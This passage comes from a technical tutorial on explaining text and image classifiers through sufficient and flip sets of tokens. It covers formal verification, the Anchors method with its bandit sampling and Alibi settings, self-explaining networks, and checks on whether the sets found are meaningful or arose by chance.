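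These certificates are also not quite full proofs, because results that run through the whole network must allow for an approximation error, which Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples. For BERT-tiny, they multiplied the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5. Attacks on 450 combinations of text and radius, including some with GPT-2, found no incorrect certificate.

A radius of 0.002 is too small for finding influential tokens. For 95 of the 100 sentences, the class held while every token moved, so the empty set is sufficient and there is no flip set of any size. The attacks flipped two of the remaining five, and the other three stayed undecided. At a radius of 0.1, the only sufficient set for La Malfa and colleagues' review was all its words. The two radii can't be compared directly because the networks have different embeddings, but any bound used for explanation has to give a result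 between those two outcomes.

The following steps help to find such a bound.

1. For each token in the text, measure the distance to its nearest words, using the same norm as the bound.
2. List the words that fall inside the proposed ball or box.
3. Check whether a sensible classifier should keep the class if those words replaced the original ones.
4. Test the text with every token free. If the class provably holds, the bound is too small to single out any tokens.
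5. Find sufficient sets for a sample of texts. If most of them contain nearly the whole text, the bound is too large.

The third step matters because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. In the BERT model that Conti and colleagues examined, the two nearest neighbours of "ashamed" were "embarrassed" and "proud". A box that includes both lets the search replace "ashamed" with "proud", which ought to change a classifier's answer. La Malfa and colleagues reduced this problem by training the embeddings on the sentiment task, which draws words with the same sentiment together.

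When the box is sensible, a proof covers many real texts. If ten words are free and each box contains 15 words, the proof covers all of the nearly 600 billion ways to fill the ten places. A counterexample is less conclusive because its embeddings may not match any real text. One can replace each moved embedding with the nearest word and run the classifier on the result. If the class flips again, the result is a real text that can be shown to the reader.

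For small flip sets, it is simpler to try every combination of replacement words than to set a bound in embedding space. With 15 candidates per token, a pair of tokens has 225 combinations and a set of three has 3,375, few enough to run the classifier on all of them. Verification is worth the effort mainly for sufficient sets, where most of the text can vary and there are far too many combinations to try.

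### Proofs for larger networks

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues start with every input fixed and try to free them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the class holds, the input stays free. Otherwise, it goes back into the set. This takes one check per input and gives a minimal set, though not necessarily the smallest possible one. The order in which inputs are tried affects the set's size. On images of handwritten digits, trying the least sensitive pixels first left an average of 153 pixels in the set, compared with 231 when the method went through the image in order.

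Merging neurons that behave alike speeds up the checks by producing a much smaller network, whose output is a range. This range always includes the original network's output, so a set that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. However, a set that is sufficient for the original may not be sufficient for the small one. In the toy example, fixing the third input alone is enough for the original network, but when all three hidden neurons are merged, the ranges for the two classes overlap. When only two are merged, the ranges don't overlap.

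When a check on the small network fails, the method runs the counterexample through the original network. If the class changes there too, the input has to stay in the set. If it doesn't, the method splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check. In the experiments, the small network started with 10% of the neurons and grew by another 10% each time. The table compares this with running every check on the full network. It gives average set sizes in pixels at time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds, in that order.

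| Images | Pixels | Set size, full network | Set size, merged neurons | Time to finish, full network (s) | Time to finish, merged neurons (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 408.7 | 204.4 | 208 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 1,024 | 448.7 | 308.2 | 1,838 | 1,181 |
| Traffic signs | 1,024 | 502.4 | 230.6 | 23,504 | 10,235 |

The CIFAR-10 network has one layer with 4.2 million weights, so it is far larger than the networks La Malfa and colleagues verified. But even with the merged neurons, a traffic sign took almost three hours. The sets also depended heavily on the radius. On the digits, raising it from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average set size from 59 to 219 pixels.

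On the same three kinds of image, only 25%, 3% and 17% of the sets from Anchors were provably sufficient. For the backward search by Carter and colleagues, the figures were 22%, 0% and 6%. Their method checks a set under one replacement rule, so these figures show how much stricter it is to require proof that the set holds within a bound.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues also ran a small test on medical texts. Merging neurons barely reduced the time, from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds, because the network had few non-linear parts. The bound applied to an embedding of the whole input, so the features in the sets, 6.67 on average, are probably not words.

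Later methods accept a larger set in exchange for speed. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) keeps every input that the verifier couldn't decide about, so the resulting set is certain to be sufficient but may be larger than the optimal one. *FAME* (2026) doesn't need to process inputs one after another, and it provides a way to measure how far its sets could be from minimal ones. It reports the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on CIFAR-10.

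Text models are harder to verify because attention multiplies quantities that all vary within the bound. Zhang and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, at a radius of 0.002. They certified its most likely next token in 45 of 50 texts when they compared it with only the other leading candidates, but in 20 when they compared it with the whole vocabulary. They ran one check per text, with every token free, and each check took about 18 seconds. At that speed, freeing the tokens of a 100-token text one at a time would take half an hour, and the leading language models of 2026 are far larger than GPT-2.

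### Training a model to supply its own sufficient sets

The other way to avoid a long search is to train the classifier to name a sufficient set along with its prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, add an output that gives each token a value between 0 and 1, and the tokens that score at least 0.5 form the set. During training, the model also has to classify a copy of the text in which the tokens outside the set are perturbed. The training minimises

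$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises a change of class on the perturbed copy, and the third penalises large sets. The weights $\lambda$ and $\xi$ balance the three terms.

With a BERT classifier for IMDb reviews and a mask token as the replacement, the trained model's sets averaged 29% of the text and kept the class in 98.1% of the test reviews. Carter and colleagues' search, run on an ordinary BERT model, found smaller sets (22.6%) that kept the class almost as often (97.9%), but it took 15 seconds per review instead of about a millisecond. On SNLI's sentence pairs, the trained model's sets were larger than the search's (39% of the text compared with 12.7%) but kept the class for 95.9% of the pairs, compared with 49.3%. Accuracy fell by less than one point on both datasets.

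The 98.1% is the share of test reviews where the set passed one check with the mask token, so it doesn't prove that any set holds. The researchers also describe a version that attacks the embeddings within a ball during training, but they used it only on images, and a failed attack doesn't rule out a more damaging change within the ball. With random tokens instead of masks, the average set grew to half of the review. Like other methods that train on perturbed texts, this one doesn't help with a classifier already in use.

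## Testing sufficient sets by sampling with Anchors

A verifier covers every change within a bound but is too slow for large classifiers, while masking the rest of the text once tests only one change. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) instead tests a large random sample of changes. It keeps a set of words, replaces other words at random many times, and accepts the set as an "anchor" if the predicted class stays the same in at least 95% of the samples.

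### Precision and coverage

Let $D$ be the distribution of random versions of a text, and $D(\cdot \mid A)$ the distribution of versions that keep all the words in $A$. The precision of $A$ is the probability that such a version has the original class:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\left[\arg\max_y f(z)_y = \hat{y}\right]$$

There are too many versions to compute this exactly, so the method estimates it from samples. $A$ is an anchor if

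$$\Pr[\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The class has to hold in at least a fraction $\tau$ of cases, usually 0.95, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the true precision is below $\tau$. Coverage is the share of all random versions that contain every word in $A$. If several sets pass, the search selects the one with the highest coverage, because it applies to the most texts.

Ribeiro and colleagues replace words with others of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar embeddings. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) shows that their released code, by default, in effect gives each word outside the set an independent 1/2 chance of being replaced with an unknown-word token. When no words are held fixed, a set of $k$ words survives in about $2^{-k}$ of the versions, so the smallest set has the highest coverage.

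The coin flips help the search find combinations of words. The earlier classifier needs both "not" and "bad" to label "The film is not bad" positive. With no words fixed, both appear in a quarter of the samples, so the precision is 0.25. Fixing "not" raises it to 0.5, fixing only "film" leaves it at 0.25, and fixing both "not" and "bad" raises it to 1. In a search that starts from a fully masked text, restoring "not" alone might have no effect because "bad" would still be missing.

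The drawback is that each sample keeps about half of the other words. Suppose a review has five adjectives, any one of which is enough for "positive". All five disappear in only one sample in 32, so even the empty set has a precision of about 0.97 and passes. An anchor can therefore fail the test for a sufficient set used so far, which perturbs every word outside the set at once. A precision of 0.95 also allows one sample in 20 to change the class, which is why so few anchors passed the verifier in the previous section.

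### Building the set

The simplest version of the search is greedy.

1. Start with the empty set.
2. Make a candidate from each word not yet in the set by adding it to the set.
3. Sample the candidates until one of them is, with high confidence, within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the highest precision.
4. Continue sampling that candidate until it is clear whether its precision is above $\tau$.
5. If it is, return the candidate. If not, go back to step 2 with the candidate as the new set.

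The search always ends, because keeping the whole text gives a precision of 1.

Ribeiro and colleagues used a beam in all their experiments. At each set size, the search keeps the $B$ candidates with the highest estimated precision and checks each against $\tau$. It stores the passing set with the highest coverage and drops every candidate whose coverage is no higher, because adding words can only reduce coverage. With coin flips, each added word halves the coverage, so the search effectively ends at the first size where a set passes.

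### Deciding which candidate to sample next

Sampling every candidate equally would waste evaluations on words that clearly don't help. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice among candidates as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who wants to find the best-paying slot machine in as few plays as possible. Each candidate is a machine, and each play is one model evaluation on a fresh sample, which scores 1 if the class stays the same and 0 if it changes.

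They use an algorithm called KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It puts a confidence interval around each candidate's precision. If the class held in a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ samples, the interval contains every value $q$ for which

$$n\left[\hat{p}\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{q} + (1-\hat{p})\ln\frac{1-\hat{p}}{1-q}\right] \le \beta$$

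The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. The value of $\beta$ depends on $\delta$, the number of candidates and the number of rounds so far.

In each round, the algorithm samples the current leader and the other candidate with the highest upper limit, since that candidate is the most likely to be better. It stops when this upper limit is no more than $\epsilon$ above the leader's lower limit.

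In this invented example, the candidates are "great", "fun" and "slow", the tolerance is 0.1, and each round adds 100 samples per chosen candidate. To keep the arithmetic simple, $\beta$ stays at 6.

| Samples of each leading word | "great": class held | "great": lower limit | "fun": class held | "fun": upper limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
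| 300 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The class stayed the same in only 50 of the first 100 samples for "slow". The upper limit for "slow" is 0.67, so the algorithm never samples it again. After the third round, the gap is below 0.1 and the algorithm chooses "great". The upper limit for "great" is 0.88, below 0.95, so it isn't an anchor and the search moves on to pairs.

This took 700 evaluations, compared with 900 if all three words had been sampled equally. With 20 candidates, 18 of them as weak as "slow", it would take 2,400 instead of 6,000. At this length, a beam search of width five with a fixed replacement rule needs only 205 evaluations to test sets of up to three tokens.

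Checking a set against the threshold can take longer than choosing it. With $\beta = 6$, it takes about 120 samples to confirm that a set with a precision of 1 is above the threshold of 0.95, about 240 for a precision of 0.99, and about 1,230 for 0.97. Distinguishing two candidates with nearly equal precision can also take a large number of samples. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using a larger $\epsilon$ or $\delta$ in that case, or capping the number of samples.

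The adaptive method doesn't always save model calls. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) compares a version of LUCB with a fixed number of samples per candidate, in a search for the causes of an event in noisy models. LUCB needed 38% fewer calls than sampling each candidate 200 times. Compared with 50 samples per candidate, it needed between 4% fewer and 12% more calls, depending on the noise.

### Settings

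Many users run Anchors through Alibi, an open-source library from the company Seldon. The table compares the settings in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments with the defaults in *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text*, Alibi's reference page for its text explainer.

| Setting | Name in Alibi | Ribeiro and colleagues | Alibi default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam size | `beam_size` | 10 | 1 |
| Precision threshold | `threshold` | 0.95 | 0.95 |
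| Accepted risk of error ($\delta$) | `delta` | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Tolerance between candidates ($\epsilon$) | `tau` | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Largest set | `max_anchor_size` | no limit | no limit |
| Samples per batch | `batch_size` | 1 | 100 |
| Stop at the first set that passes | `stop_on_first` | no | yes |

The names are easy to confuse, because `tau` in Alibi is the tolerance and not the precision threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues call $\tau$.

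Alibi's default beam size is 1, which makes the search greedy and therefore different from the one Ribeiro and colleagues tested. Anyone using the defaults should try a larger beam on a sample of texts before relying on the results. A larger batch bases each estimate on more samples, but it can use more evaluations than necessary when a few samples would be enough.

Alibi is also less strict than the 0.95 threshold suggests. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base module* lists a margin of 0.05 around the desired precision, so a set whose estimate is above 0.95 can pass once its lower limit exceeds 0.90. With this margin, the set with a precision of 0.97 in the calculation above would need about 160 samples instead of 1,230.

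Alibi also lets the user set the probability of replacing a word, which is 0.5 by default. If the user sets it to 1 and chooses the unknown-word token as the replacement, every sample for a given set is the same text, so one evaluation shows whether the set is sufficient and no bandit algorithm is needed. Alibi can also replace words with similar words or with a language model's suggestions, which can hide a word's effect in the same way as averaging over fill-ins.

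Seldon's *Anchors*, a guide to the method, explains that an empty anchor means the class rarely changes under the replacements, which is common with very unbalanced data. A long anchor with low coverage suggests that the text is close to the boundary between two classes. In a census data example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier predicted a high income with a probability of only 0.57, and the anchor needed nine conditions. If no set meets the precision threshold, Alibi returns one that falls short, so the reported precision is always worth checking. With texts, this is mainly a risk when the user limits the size of the set.

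### The user study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict what a classifier will do. The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They worked with two tables of data, one on income and one on whether released prisoners were arrested again, and with a system that answers questions about images.

For each table, participants first saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. Before the first explanation and after each one, they predicted the classifier's output for ten new cases. They saw LIME explanations for one table and anchors for the other. For the images, they predicted answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. Participants were told to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. The next table shows the results before any explanation and after the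 first one.

| Task | Correct, none (%) | Correct, LIME (%) | Correct, anchors (%) | Attempted, none (%) | Attempted, LIME (%) | Attempted, anchors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
| Rearrest | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 63.5 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| First image | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 39.8 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Second image | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 30.8 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

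The shares of correct answers cover only the cases that participants attempted. On the income data, people with an anchor got roughly 43% of all cases right and none wrong. With LIME, they got about 61% right and 28% wrong. So people mainly learned from the anchors when not to guess. They were also faster with anchors, taking 4 to 14 seconds per prediction compared with 9 to 29 with LIME, and 21 of the 26 participants preferred anchors.

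Anchors did not outperform LIME on every task. On the rearrest data, people with one LIME explanation were just as accurate and attempted more than twice as many cases. On the income data, after a second explanation, people were slightly more accurate with LIME (89.9% compared with 87.4%) and still attempted more cases. None of the tasks was text classification. The closest was answering questions about images, where the anchors were words from the question. One anchor was the word "What", which showed that the system would answer "dog" even to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

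### What Anchors returns for simple text classifiers

Lopardo and colleagues checked the method on classifiers whose important words are known. They prove results for an exhaustive version of Anchors, which tests every set, keeps the smallest ones that reach the precision threshold and returns the most precise of these. They assume two classes and a classifier that uses only word counts, with more weight on words that are rare in the collection. For such a classifier, replacing a word with an unknown token has the same effect as deleting it.

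Exhaustive Anchors provably never includes a word the classifier ignores. The released code, which uses sampling and doesn't test every set, can include such a word. In one test, "indie" appeared in four anchors although the classifier didn't use it.

Anchors can also leave out important words. Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" whenever a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly returns both words. If "very" occurs five times, it returns only "good". Each "very" is removed independently with probability 1/2, so all five disappear in only $1/2^5$, or 3.1%, of samples. Keeping "good" alone then gives a precision of 96.9%, which is above the threshold. With four occurrences, all of them disappear in 6.25% of samples, which puts "good" alone below the threshold, so "very" has to stay in the set. Lopardo and colleagues ran the released code 100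 times on each version of the review, and "very" usually dropped out of the anchor once it occurred five times.

Yet the decision still depends on "very", since deleting every occurrence flips the class. Raising the threshold to 0.99 doesn't fix this, because the same problem arises when the word occurs seven times. A better remedy is to replace all occurrences of a word together, as LIME does, but that wouldn't help with the five different adjectives, which are left out of the anchor for the same reason.

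For linear classifiers, Lopardo and colleagues prove, under a few conditions, that a close approximation of exhaustive Anchors includes only words that favour the predicted class. It adds them in order of their weight in the classifier multiplied by their rarity. The released code, however, followed this order only loosely. Lopardo and colleagues compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words, dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in either.

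| Texts | All positive predictions | Predictions with a probability below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The overlap is lower for confident predictions because many sets of the same size reach the threshold, and the code returns one of them as the anchor more or less at random. It therefore makes sense to run the search several times for these predictions and see which words recur.

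In neural networks of 3 to 20 layers, the anchors overlapped about as much with the words that had the largest gradients, again weighted by rarity. Lopardo and colleagues suggest ranking words this way as a faster substitute when gradients are available. These networks also worked from word counts, so the result may not hold for language models, which take word order into account.

### The cost on language models

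Sampling is slow over a large collection of texts. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, ran the released code on 10,000 documents, which took almost two days, or about 17 seconds per document. They wanted to list the words that most often act as anchors on their own, and they made this search up to 30 times faster. They reduced the number of suggestions per word from the language model that fills the gaps from 500 to 50, which didn't harm the results. They also lowered the precision threshold for words that had often been anchors before and skipped words that could no longer make the list. These last two changes suit a list for the whole collection but not a careful explanation of one text.

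Each evaluation takes far longer when the classifier is a large language model. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) ran Anchors on Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, with 2,100 film-review comments. Explaining each comment took 513 seconds on average, and the full set took about 300 hours. They used a $\delta$ of 0.6, which they describe as the default, although Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.05 and Alibi uses 0.1. A smaller $\delta$ widens the confidence intervals, so those settings would take even longer.

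Their method, MAnchors, reuses part of the work from earlier texts.

1. Compare the new text's embedding with those of the texts in memory, and find the most similar one.
2. If the similarity is below 0.6, run Anchors in full. Store the text with an intermediate set from the search, one that reached a precision of 0.8 on the way to 0.95.
3. If the similarity is high enough, take the stored set and swap each of its words for the word in the new text that is closest in meaning.
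4. Use a few samples to remove swapped words that contribute little.
5. Continue the normal search from the remaining words until the set reaches 0.95.

For example, the stored text may be "This is the best movie that I've ever seen", with the set {best}. For the new text "He was really nice today and helped me a lot", the search can start from {nice} instead of the empty set. The method stores intermediate sets because they are shorter and more general than finished anchors, so they apply to more texts.

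| Classifier and texts | Anchors (s) | MAnchors (s) | Fewer samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 513 | 59 | 87 |
| Gemma 2 2B, film-review sentences | 270 | 59 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 2B, news stories | 259 | 89 | 66 |
| Random forest, film reviews | 32 | 19 | 32 |

The sets became longer. With Llama, the average length rose from 4.34 to 5.39 words and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues explain that when the stored text isn't similar enough, the swapped words may have little to do with the new decision, and the search has to add more words to reach the threshold. A bad match therefore lengthens the set but doesn't lower its precision, because the finished set must still pass the sampling test on the new text.

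The extra words matter to anyone looking for a small set, since the search in step 5 never removes words. The deletion check described earlier would find some of them. It has to sample each smaller set, but rejecting a set with a precision of 0.80 takes only about 40 samples at $\beta = 6$. Requiring a closer match also improves the sets, but fewer texts benefit from the memory.

Reuse saves nothing at first because the memory is empty. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this phase ended within 100 inputs per category. The method therefore suits a large batch of similar texts better than an audit of a few unusual ones.

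## Judging whether the tokens found explain the decision

A set of tokens can pass every test described so far and still mean nothing to a reader. Feng and colleagues showed this in 2018 by removing as many words as possible from a text without changing the model's prediction. The remaining words, often only one or two, were a sufficient set, but people who saw only those words did much worse at the task.

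### Texts cut to one or two words

The experiment covered three tasks: marking the phrase in a passage that answers a question (SQuAD), answering a question about an image (VQA), and classifying sentence pairs (SNLI). The search removed words only from the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only from the second sentence in SNLI. At each step, it used gradients to find the words with the least effect on the prediction and tried removing them, with a beam width of five. Wider beams gave similar results.

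One SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. The search cut the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

Another question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The passage names the practice grounds of two teams, so a person can't answer without the team's name. But "Broncos" was the least important word to the model. The search removed it first, and the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. The leave-one-out score wouldn't have highlighted the word either.

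Feng and colleagues then tested crowd workers on 200 examples per task that the model had got right. One group saw the original texts and another saw the shortened ones. In a second test, workers chose whether they preferred each shortened text or one of the same length made by removing words at random. The table also shows results after retraining, which the next part explains.

| Task | Human score, original text | Human score, shortened text | Same, retrained model | Preferred to random words (%) | Same, retrained model (%) |
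|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 | 53.70 | 62.75 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.40 | 27.66 | 32.37 | 42.31 | 50.62 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.50 | 50.64 | 58.94 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.20 | 60.60 | 63.90 | 49.87 | 56.92 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 51.85 | 61.60 | 61.88 |

The SQuAD scores are F1, which measures an answer's overlap with the correct one, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. For SNLI and SQuAD, people liked the search's words about as much as random ones. But accuracy fell unevenly, and only slightly for "neither", probably because that is the natural answer when there is too little information. People recognised 61% of the contradictions, well above the third they would get by guessing, so some of the shortened sentences still made sense.

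### Overconfidence or patterns in the data

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the models. Training rewards a model for giving the correct label a high probability on complete texts, but doesn't train it to lower its confidence on texts that make no sense, so its confidence stays high as the search removes words. Overtraining doesn't seem to be the cause, because the search gave similar results on versions of the SQuAD model saved after each pass through the training data.

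If overconfidence is the problem, teaching the model to be unsure about shortened texts should help. They collected such texts, $\tilde{x}$, from the training data and trained the model further to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(x)_y + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H(f(\tilde{x}))$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when every class is equally probable, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The average shortened SQuAD question then grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and the average SNLI sentence from 1.50 to 2.20. Accuracy on complete texts hardly changed. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened texts did not produce this improvement.

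People did better with the new texts on every row of the table except "neither", but their SQuAD score was still far below the score for full questions.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) propose a different cause in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They used the backward search for sufficient sets to choose 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, and kept only those. A ResNet classified these reduced images with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for full images. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, it did no better than guessing among the ten classes. Four people who classified 100 of the reduced images averaged 19.2% accuracy.

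They then trained new networks on only the remnants, and these reached 95.0% on the remnants of unseen images. If the first network had merely been overconfident about meaningless pixels, the new ones should have had little to learn. The researchers conclude that the pixels carry real statistical patterns that people can't recognise. This argument is weakened by the fact that the first network chose the pixels after processing the whole image, so their positions may themselves reveal the class.

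Something similar may happen in text. Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened SNLI sentences to a model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. A quirk of one model would be unlikely to carry over so often. Earlier research had found that SNLI's second sentences contain cues that let a model guess the label without the first sentence. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* later reported that language models for code rely on such patterns, and reduced that reliance by masking whole words in training and combining several models.

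When debugging a model, it matters why a set of tokens works. A set that works because of a pattern in the data exposes a shortcut that the developers probably want to remove, while one that works only because the model is overconfident reveals little about what the model learned. Carter, Jain and colleagues add that a method that favours sensible-looking explanations would hide the shortcut.

In either case, the set correctly describes how the model behaves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes faithfulness as reporting what the model does, as opposed to what a human would do with the same input. The model gives the same answer when "did" is the entire question, so that result is faithful in this sense. But the model may not have relied on "did" when it read the full question, and the word may not tell a reader anything. Small flip sets are less prone to this problem than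 small sufficient sets.

### Whether a stronger search finds accidents

A search that tries more combinations is more likely to find one that works by accident. Removing a word may cause a large drop in one partial sentence and almost none in others. LIME averages over many partial sentences, which hides such accidents, while beam search looks for large drops. Zhou and Shah describe this as the concern that the explainer is "attacking" the model, and they tested for it in three ways on their ranking of all the words in a sentence.

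Zhou and Shah first added random noise to the ranks. If the ranking depended on words disappearing in one exact order, its scores should fall sharply when the order changes. At the highest noise level, a standard deviation of four ranks, neighbouring words swap places 43% of the time and words five ranks apart 19% of the time. The beam search ranking lost slightly more than the others on comprehensiveness and on the share of words removed before the prediction flips, but it still scored best. They conclude that there is at most slight overfitting to the model.

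The second check compared the words' scores with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is. Beam search agreed with the ratings better than every other method except LIME, although no method agreed closely. This check assumes that the classifier mainly uses words that express sentiment.

The third test used classifiers with a known cue. Zhou and Shah gave the training sentences random labels, so that the original words couldn't predict them, and then planted text that matched the new label. The cue was a word such as "excellent" or "awful", a sentence such as "This is a great movie!", or a set of replacements, such as changing every article to "the" for one class and "a" for the other. They planted cues in one class or both. For a sentence with five planted words, the score was the fraction of those words that ranked in the top five.

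| Planted cue | Beam search | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| One word, one class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| A sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| A sentence, one class | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Replaced words, one class | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

Beam search found single words perfectly, had mixed results with sentences and did poorly with replacements. Zhou and Shah point out that deleting words can't create the other class's cue. If both classes have a cue, deleting "This is a great movie!" leaves the classifier without evidence for either class. If only positive texts have a cue, its absence is evidence for "negative", which suits a search that deletes words. The scoring may also explain part of the shortfall, because it requires every word of the planted sentence even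 though the classifier may need only "great".

These results are reassuring about rankings, but less so about flip sets. A ranking's score averages over every number of removed words, so one lucky removal barely affects it. But a search for a flip set stops at the first size where any set works, so one lucky removal is enough to end it.

### Six checks

The following checks apply to a flip set that the search has found. The planted-cue test evaluates the search itself, so it is needed only once per classifier and dataset.

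| Check | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets | Perturb random sets of the same size in the same text | Many of them also flip the class |
| Second replacement rule | Perturb the same tokens in another way | The class no longer flips |
| Retrained copies | Train the classifier again with other random seeds and perturb the same tokens | Only the original copy flips |
| Planted cue | Train a copy on texts with an added word that gives away the class, then run the search on it | The search returns other words |
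| Paraphrases | Reword the rest of the text and perturb the same tokens | The class flips in only a few versions |
| Disjoint sets | Protect the tokens already found and search again | The search keeps finding equally small sets of unrelated words |

The random sets must be the same size as the set found, because removing more text changes more predictions, whichever text is removed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies this principle to different kinds of explanation by perturbing the same number of distinct tokens for each. Otherwise, an explanation made of long phrases could score well just by covering more of the text.

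A flip under a second replacement rule does not fully prove that the tokens explain the decision, because both perturbed texts may be unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is stricter and counts a perturbation as valid only if the model's training included inputs perturbed in that way.

The image classifiers failed the check with retrained copies. One ResNet classified the remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second copy trained with a different seed reached only 25.8% on the same remnants. A set that fails this check may still correctly explain the original classifier's decision, which is enough for an audit of that decision, but it is poor evidence about the training data or how the next version will behave. If the comparison uses comprehensiveness instead of flips, the scores need rescaling. Edin and colleagues rescale them separately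 for each model, setting the lowest score that beam search can reach on a text to 0 and the highest to 1.

Zhou and Shah's results suggest planting the cue as a single word added to one class only. Before blaming the search for missing the cue, it is worth checking that deleting the word flips the class. A useful opposite test comes from *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), which uses a controlled setting where no particular word or position should carry any signal about the class. If an explanation method still favours certain words or positions there, the bias comes from the method.

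Paraphrases show whether the flip depends on the exact wording of the rest of the text. Suppose a language model rewords a review 20 times without changing the two words in the flip set, and the classifier gives all 20 versions the original class. If perturbing the two words flips 17 of the versions, the words matter in many contexts. If it flips only 2 of them, the original flip probably depended on a detail of the surrounding wording. A paraphrase can also fail to flip for reasons that don't count against the two words, such as an added word of praise, so the failures are worth reading.

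A search can find several disjoint flip sets that all make sense, such as "not" and "bad" in "The film is not bad". But if a search on a long review returns {the, evening}, then {of, seat} and then {was, which}, the classifier's score is probably so close to the boundary between classes that almost any change to the text flips the prediction. Reporting only the first pair would make those two words look unusually important.

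A small sufficient set can also be a warning that the classification is wrong. Carter, Jain and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, even though the classifier was less confident about the misclassified images and would normally need more pixels to reach the same threshold.

### How many flips to expect by chance

Scoring higher than a typical random set is weak evidence that the tokens found explain the decision, because the search chose them as the best of hundreds or thousands of sets.

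Suppose that perturbing an irrelevant set of tokens flips the class with probability $p$, simply because the damaged text happens to fall on the other side of the boundary. If the search tests $N$ such sets and the results are independent, the probability of at least one chance flip is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

The table uses the earlier counts for a beam of five and sets of up to three tokens.

| Tokens in the text | Sets tested | At least one chance flip, $p$ = 1 in 1,000 | At least one chance flip, $p$ = 1 in 10,000 |
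|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 205 | 19% | 2% |
| 100 | 1,085 | 66% | 10% |
| 500 | 5,485 | 99.6% | 42% |

Even if only one irrelevant set in 1,000 flips the class, a search on a 100-token text will probably find one. This estimate is rough. Sets that share tokens tend to give similar results, which makes a chance flip somewhat less likely than estimated, but the search also favours sets that have already lowered the probability, which makes a chance flip more likely.

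Estimating $p$ from random sets takes a lot of them. If 1,000 random sets produce no flip, $p$ could still be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate 1,085 tests would have a 96% chance of producing at least one flip by accident. Bringing that chance below 5% requires a $p$ of less than about 1 in 21,000. Confirming such a low $p$ takes roughly 63,000 random sets without a flip, or about 11 minutes at 100 texts a second. Any flips need a closer look, since some random sets will contain tokens that matter.

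Confirming a set separately from finding it takes less computation. Once the search has chosen a set, trying it on a paraphrase is a single test rather than one of 1,085. If the first flip was an accident and the paraphrase behaves like a fresh text, the probability of a second accidental flip is 1 in 1,000. In practice it will be higher because a paraphrase resembles the original, so several paraphrases are better than one.

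### Large language models

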